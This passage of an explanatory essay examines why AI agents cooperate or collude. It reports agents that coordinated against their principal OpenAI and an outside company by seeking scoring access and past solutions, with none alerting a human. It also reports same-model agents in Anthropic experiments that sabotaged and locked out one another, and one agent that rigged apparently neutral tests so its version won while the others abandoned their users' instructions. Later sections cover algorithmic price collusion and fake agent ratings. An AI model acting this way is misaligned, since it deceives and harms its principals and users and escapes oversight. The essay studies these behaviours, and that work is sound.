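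They also made rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, post "HOLD" to ask others to wait, or post "VETO" to block a plan. When one shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent checked how the group had handled an earlier absence. It announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file from a backup. The owner later thanked it. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes on a risky proposal before going ahead, and a third complained that somebody had changed shared work despite its HOLD.

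Some agents ran experiments that could crash them or ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the result.

### Which mechanism was at work?

**Direct reciprocity** would explain why agents answered each other's questions and kept up long exchanges, but agents rarely offered help explicitly in exchange for help. Reciprocity also cannot explain the riskiest help, because coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left, and an agent about to stop running cannot be helped in return.

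**Reputation** has the same difficulty with agents that are about to stop. Before then, reputation could have played a part, because each name usually belonged to one agent and everyone could read the board. But any agent could post under another's name. Agents began signing messages cryptographically only on 13 July, after one accidentally impersonated another. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages that day, less than 1% of all messages other than files. They seem to have wanted to prove who was giving an order, not to keep a record of who had helped. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

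**Shared origin** is a plausible explanation because all the agents ran on OpenAI models, about 95% of them on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents wrote about helping their "peers" and the "collective", sometimes adding that they would gain nothing themselves. In contrast, models that cooperated with similar partners in the similarity experiments by Kundu and colleagues mostly cited their own payoff.

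The agents' own rules helped them coordinate, but Wijk and colleagues describe no fines or exclusion for breaking them. Agents relied on persuasion instead. When one volunteer tried to postpone a risky experiment, another agent urged it to keep its promise and argued that the result would help hundreds of others.

**Group selection** fits least well, since no rival groups competed and nobody copied the more successful agents. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents built new ones two days later. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that removing such groups will favour the most covert and persistent ones. For that to happen, later agents would have to inherit something from the groups that survived. Here the same model may have had the same idea again, since two agents independently invented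 personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other.

Agents may also have learned to obey other agents. Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to training in which agents worked under another agent's direction. An agent trained this way might accept a peer's assignment regardless of what it stood to gain. One agent that volunteered reasoned that it should "obey collective". However, agents also gave help that nobody had asked for, which obedience does not explain.

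### Helping when there is little to lose

Expecting to fail anyway gave many agents another reason to take risks for the group. Some had concluded that their task was impossible. Others wrongly believed they would be disqualified because they had seen the answer by a forbidden route.

Suppose an experiment would end an agent's run but raise the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 300 others. Together they gain 0.3 expected passes. The table shows how much weight the agent must give to another agent's success, compared with its own, before volunteering makes sense:

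| Agent's own chance of passing | Expected loss from volunteering | Weight needed on others' success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.67 |

An agent that is almost sure to fail needs to care very little about the others, while one with an even chance would have to value their success more than its own. The agents' reasoning sometimes followed this logic. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed because "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own task too great.

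When an agent has almost nothing to lose by helping, it is hard to tell whether reciprocity, reputation or group selection explains the help, because even a very weak form of any of them would be enough to produce it, and an agent with nothing to lose needs no incentive to help.

### Why the record cannot settle the question

The agents had lasting names, a public board, a common model and similar goals all at once. To separate the effects of these factors, researchers would have to change one at a time, for instance by giving agents new names every hour or adding agents from another developer. They would also need to test agents with solvable tasks, because those agents would have more to lose by helping. Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

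Their main set of transcripts covers agents that had used the board, so it can show what those agents did there but not how likely an agent is to cooperate when it gets the chance.

The agents' stated reasons do not settle the matter either. An AI classifier labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and one agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents |
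|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or the division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or reciprocity | 21 |

The last category combines motives that belong to different mechanisms. The investigators also had no time to check the labels in detail and had to leave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing and may have made their teamwork look more impressive than it was.

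The group was an unintended coalition, whatever held it together. Its members helped one another at the expense of both OpenAI, which was their principal, and an outside company. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some raised their concerns on the board instead. Agents rarely restrained one another there, though one dropped a plan to contact an outsider after another vetoed it on ethical grounds.

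Other developers' agents have also coordinated without permission. Anderson describes a UK AI Security Institute report that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

### Copies in conflict

Agents that run the same model do not necessarily cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three agents running the same model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first.

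Agents on every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, or did not end. Mythos agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

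The conflict began much as a chain of retaliation does between tit-for-tat players, with an agent treating an unintended obstruction as a hostile act. But these agents escalated. Suppose that each reply does k times as much damage as the act that provoked it, and that the first act does 1 unit. The total is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Suppose the first harm does 1 unit of damage and each reply does k times the damage of the one before. If k is 0.5, the total damage never exceeds 2 units. If k is 1, as in tit-for-tat, the damage continues at the same rate. If k is 1.5, the tenth reply alone does about 58 units of damage.

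Forgiveness would only have paused the fight, because the program could not be in three languages at once and the next agent to install its version would have started the fight again. In the successful truces, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce without involving a human by agreeing to keep whichever version ran fastest. The agent writing in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version. When it won, the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions, so those users would not have got what they asked for.

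Agents can also serve a group badly without fighting. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four everyday settings in which several users shared resources such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped.

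### Prices at German petrol stations

Sellers' agents can coordinate prices when they should compete. In another experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The experiment had no real customers, so evidence of actual harm has to come from markets.

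The best-known study of a real market concerns petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu published it in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. They had detailed price data but no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred which stations used it from abrupt changes in how often a station adjusted its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals.

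A station that adopts the software may differ from others in ways that also affect its margin, the gap between its price and the wholesale cost. For example, a new competitor nearby might lower the margin and also prompt the owner to buy the software. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, because a decision at headquarters should depend little on conditions around any single station.

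| Local market | Margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station | No clear increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No clear increase |
| Two stations, both adopt | Increase |

The 2020 working paper estimated that margins rose 28% when both stations adopted, and 9% on average across all adopting stations with competitors. The published version found the same pattern, and found that in markets with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about €1.12 to the price of 50 litres.

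If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The working paper found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit algorithms that slowly learned not to undercut each other.

An abrupt change in pricing could reflect new management rather than new software, and a brand's headquarters might have introduced the software along with other changes that affected margins. Even if the software did raise prices, the study does not show how. The algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts, which German stations can notice quickly because they have to report price changes almost immediately. But prices can also rise without any threat of punishment, or because competing stations buy software from the same supplier. To distinguish between these explanations,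 researchers would need the algorithms themselves, or a case in which one station cut its price for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

### Reputation registries

Developers have started building public records of how AI agents behave. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. Under the standard, one registry holds agents' identities, another holds feedback about them, and a third lets them request independent checks of their work. The registries have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026.

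So far, the feedback is poor evidence of how an agent has behaved. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes safeguards for payments between agents, reports that over 98% of the feedback on three blockchains includes neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A reader cannot tell from such feedback whether the reviewer ever dealt with the agent, though it may still be accurate. One top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent's score above 90, which a buyer might use as a threshold for trust.

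Such a rating is almost free. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) calculates what it takes to post one:

| Blockchain | Price of one fabricated rating | Ratings for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $0.0027 | About 370 |
| BNB Smart Chain | $0.0042 | About 240 |
| Ethereum | $0.055 | About 18 |

The study found widespread signs that operators were using false identities to manipulate ratings on all three. The contracts stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times, which would cost about $3 at the price in the table.

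These figures show how easily someone could fake a good reputation, but not how much damage this has done. The damage depends on how many agents choose partners by these scores and how much money they entrust to those partners.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends linking feedback to verifiable transactions, limiting each reviewer's influence and adding a standard defence against false identities. Linking feedback to payments would stop reviewers who had never paid for anything, but an operator with two accounts could still pass the same money back and forth, losing only the transaction fees, and collect a genuine proof of payment each time. *AgentValve* also points out that the registries do not limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting a score. An agent could earn a high rating through many small sales, or buy one for a few cents, and then cheat on a single large order.
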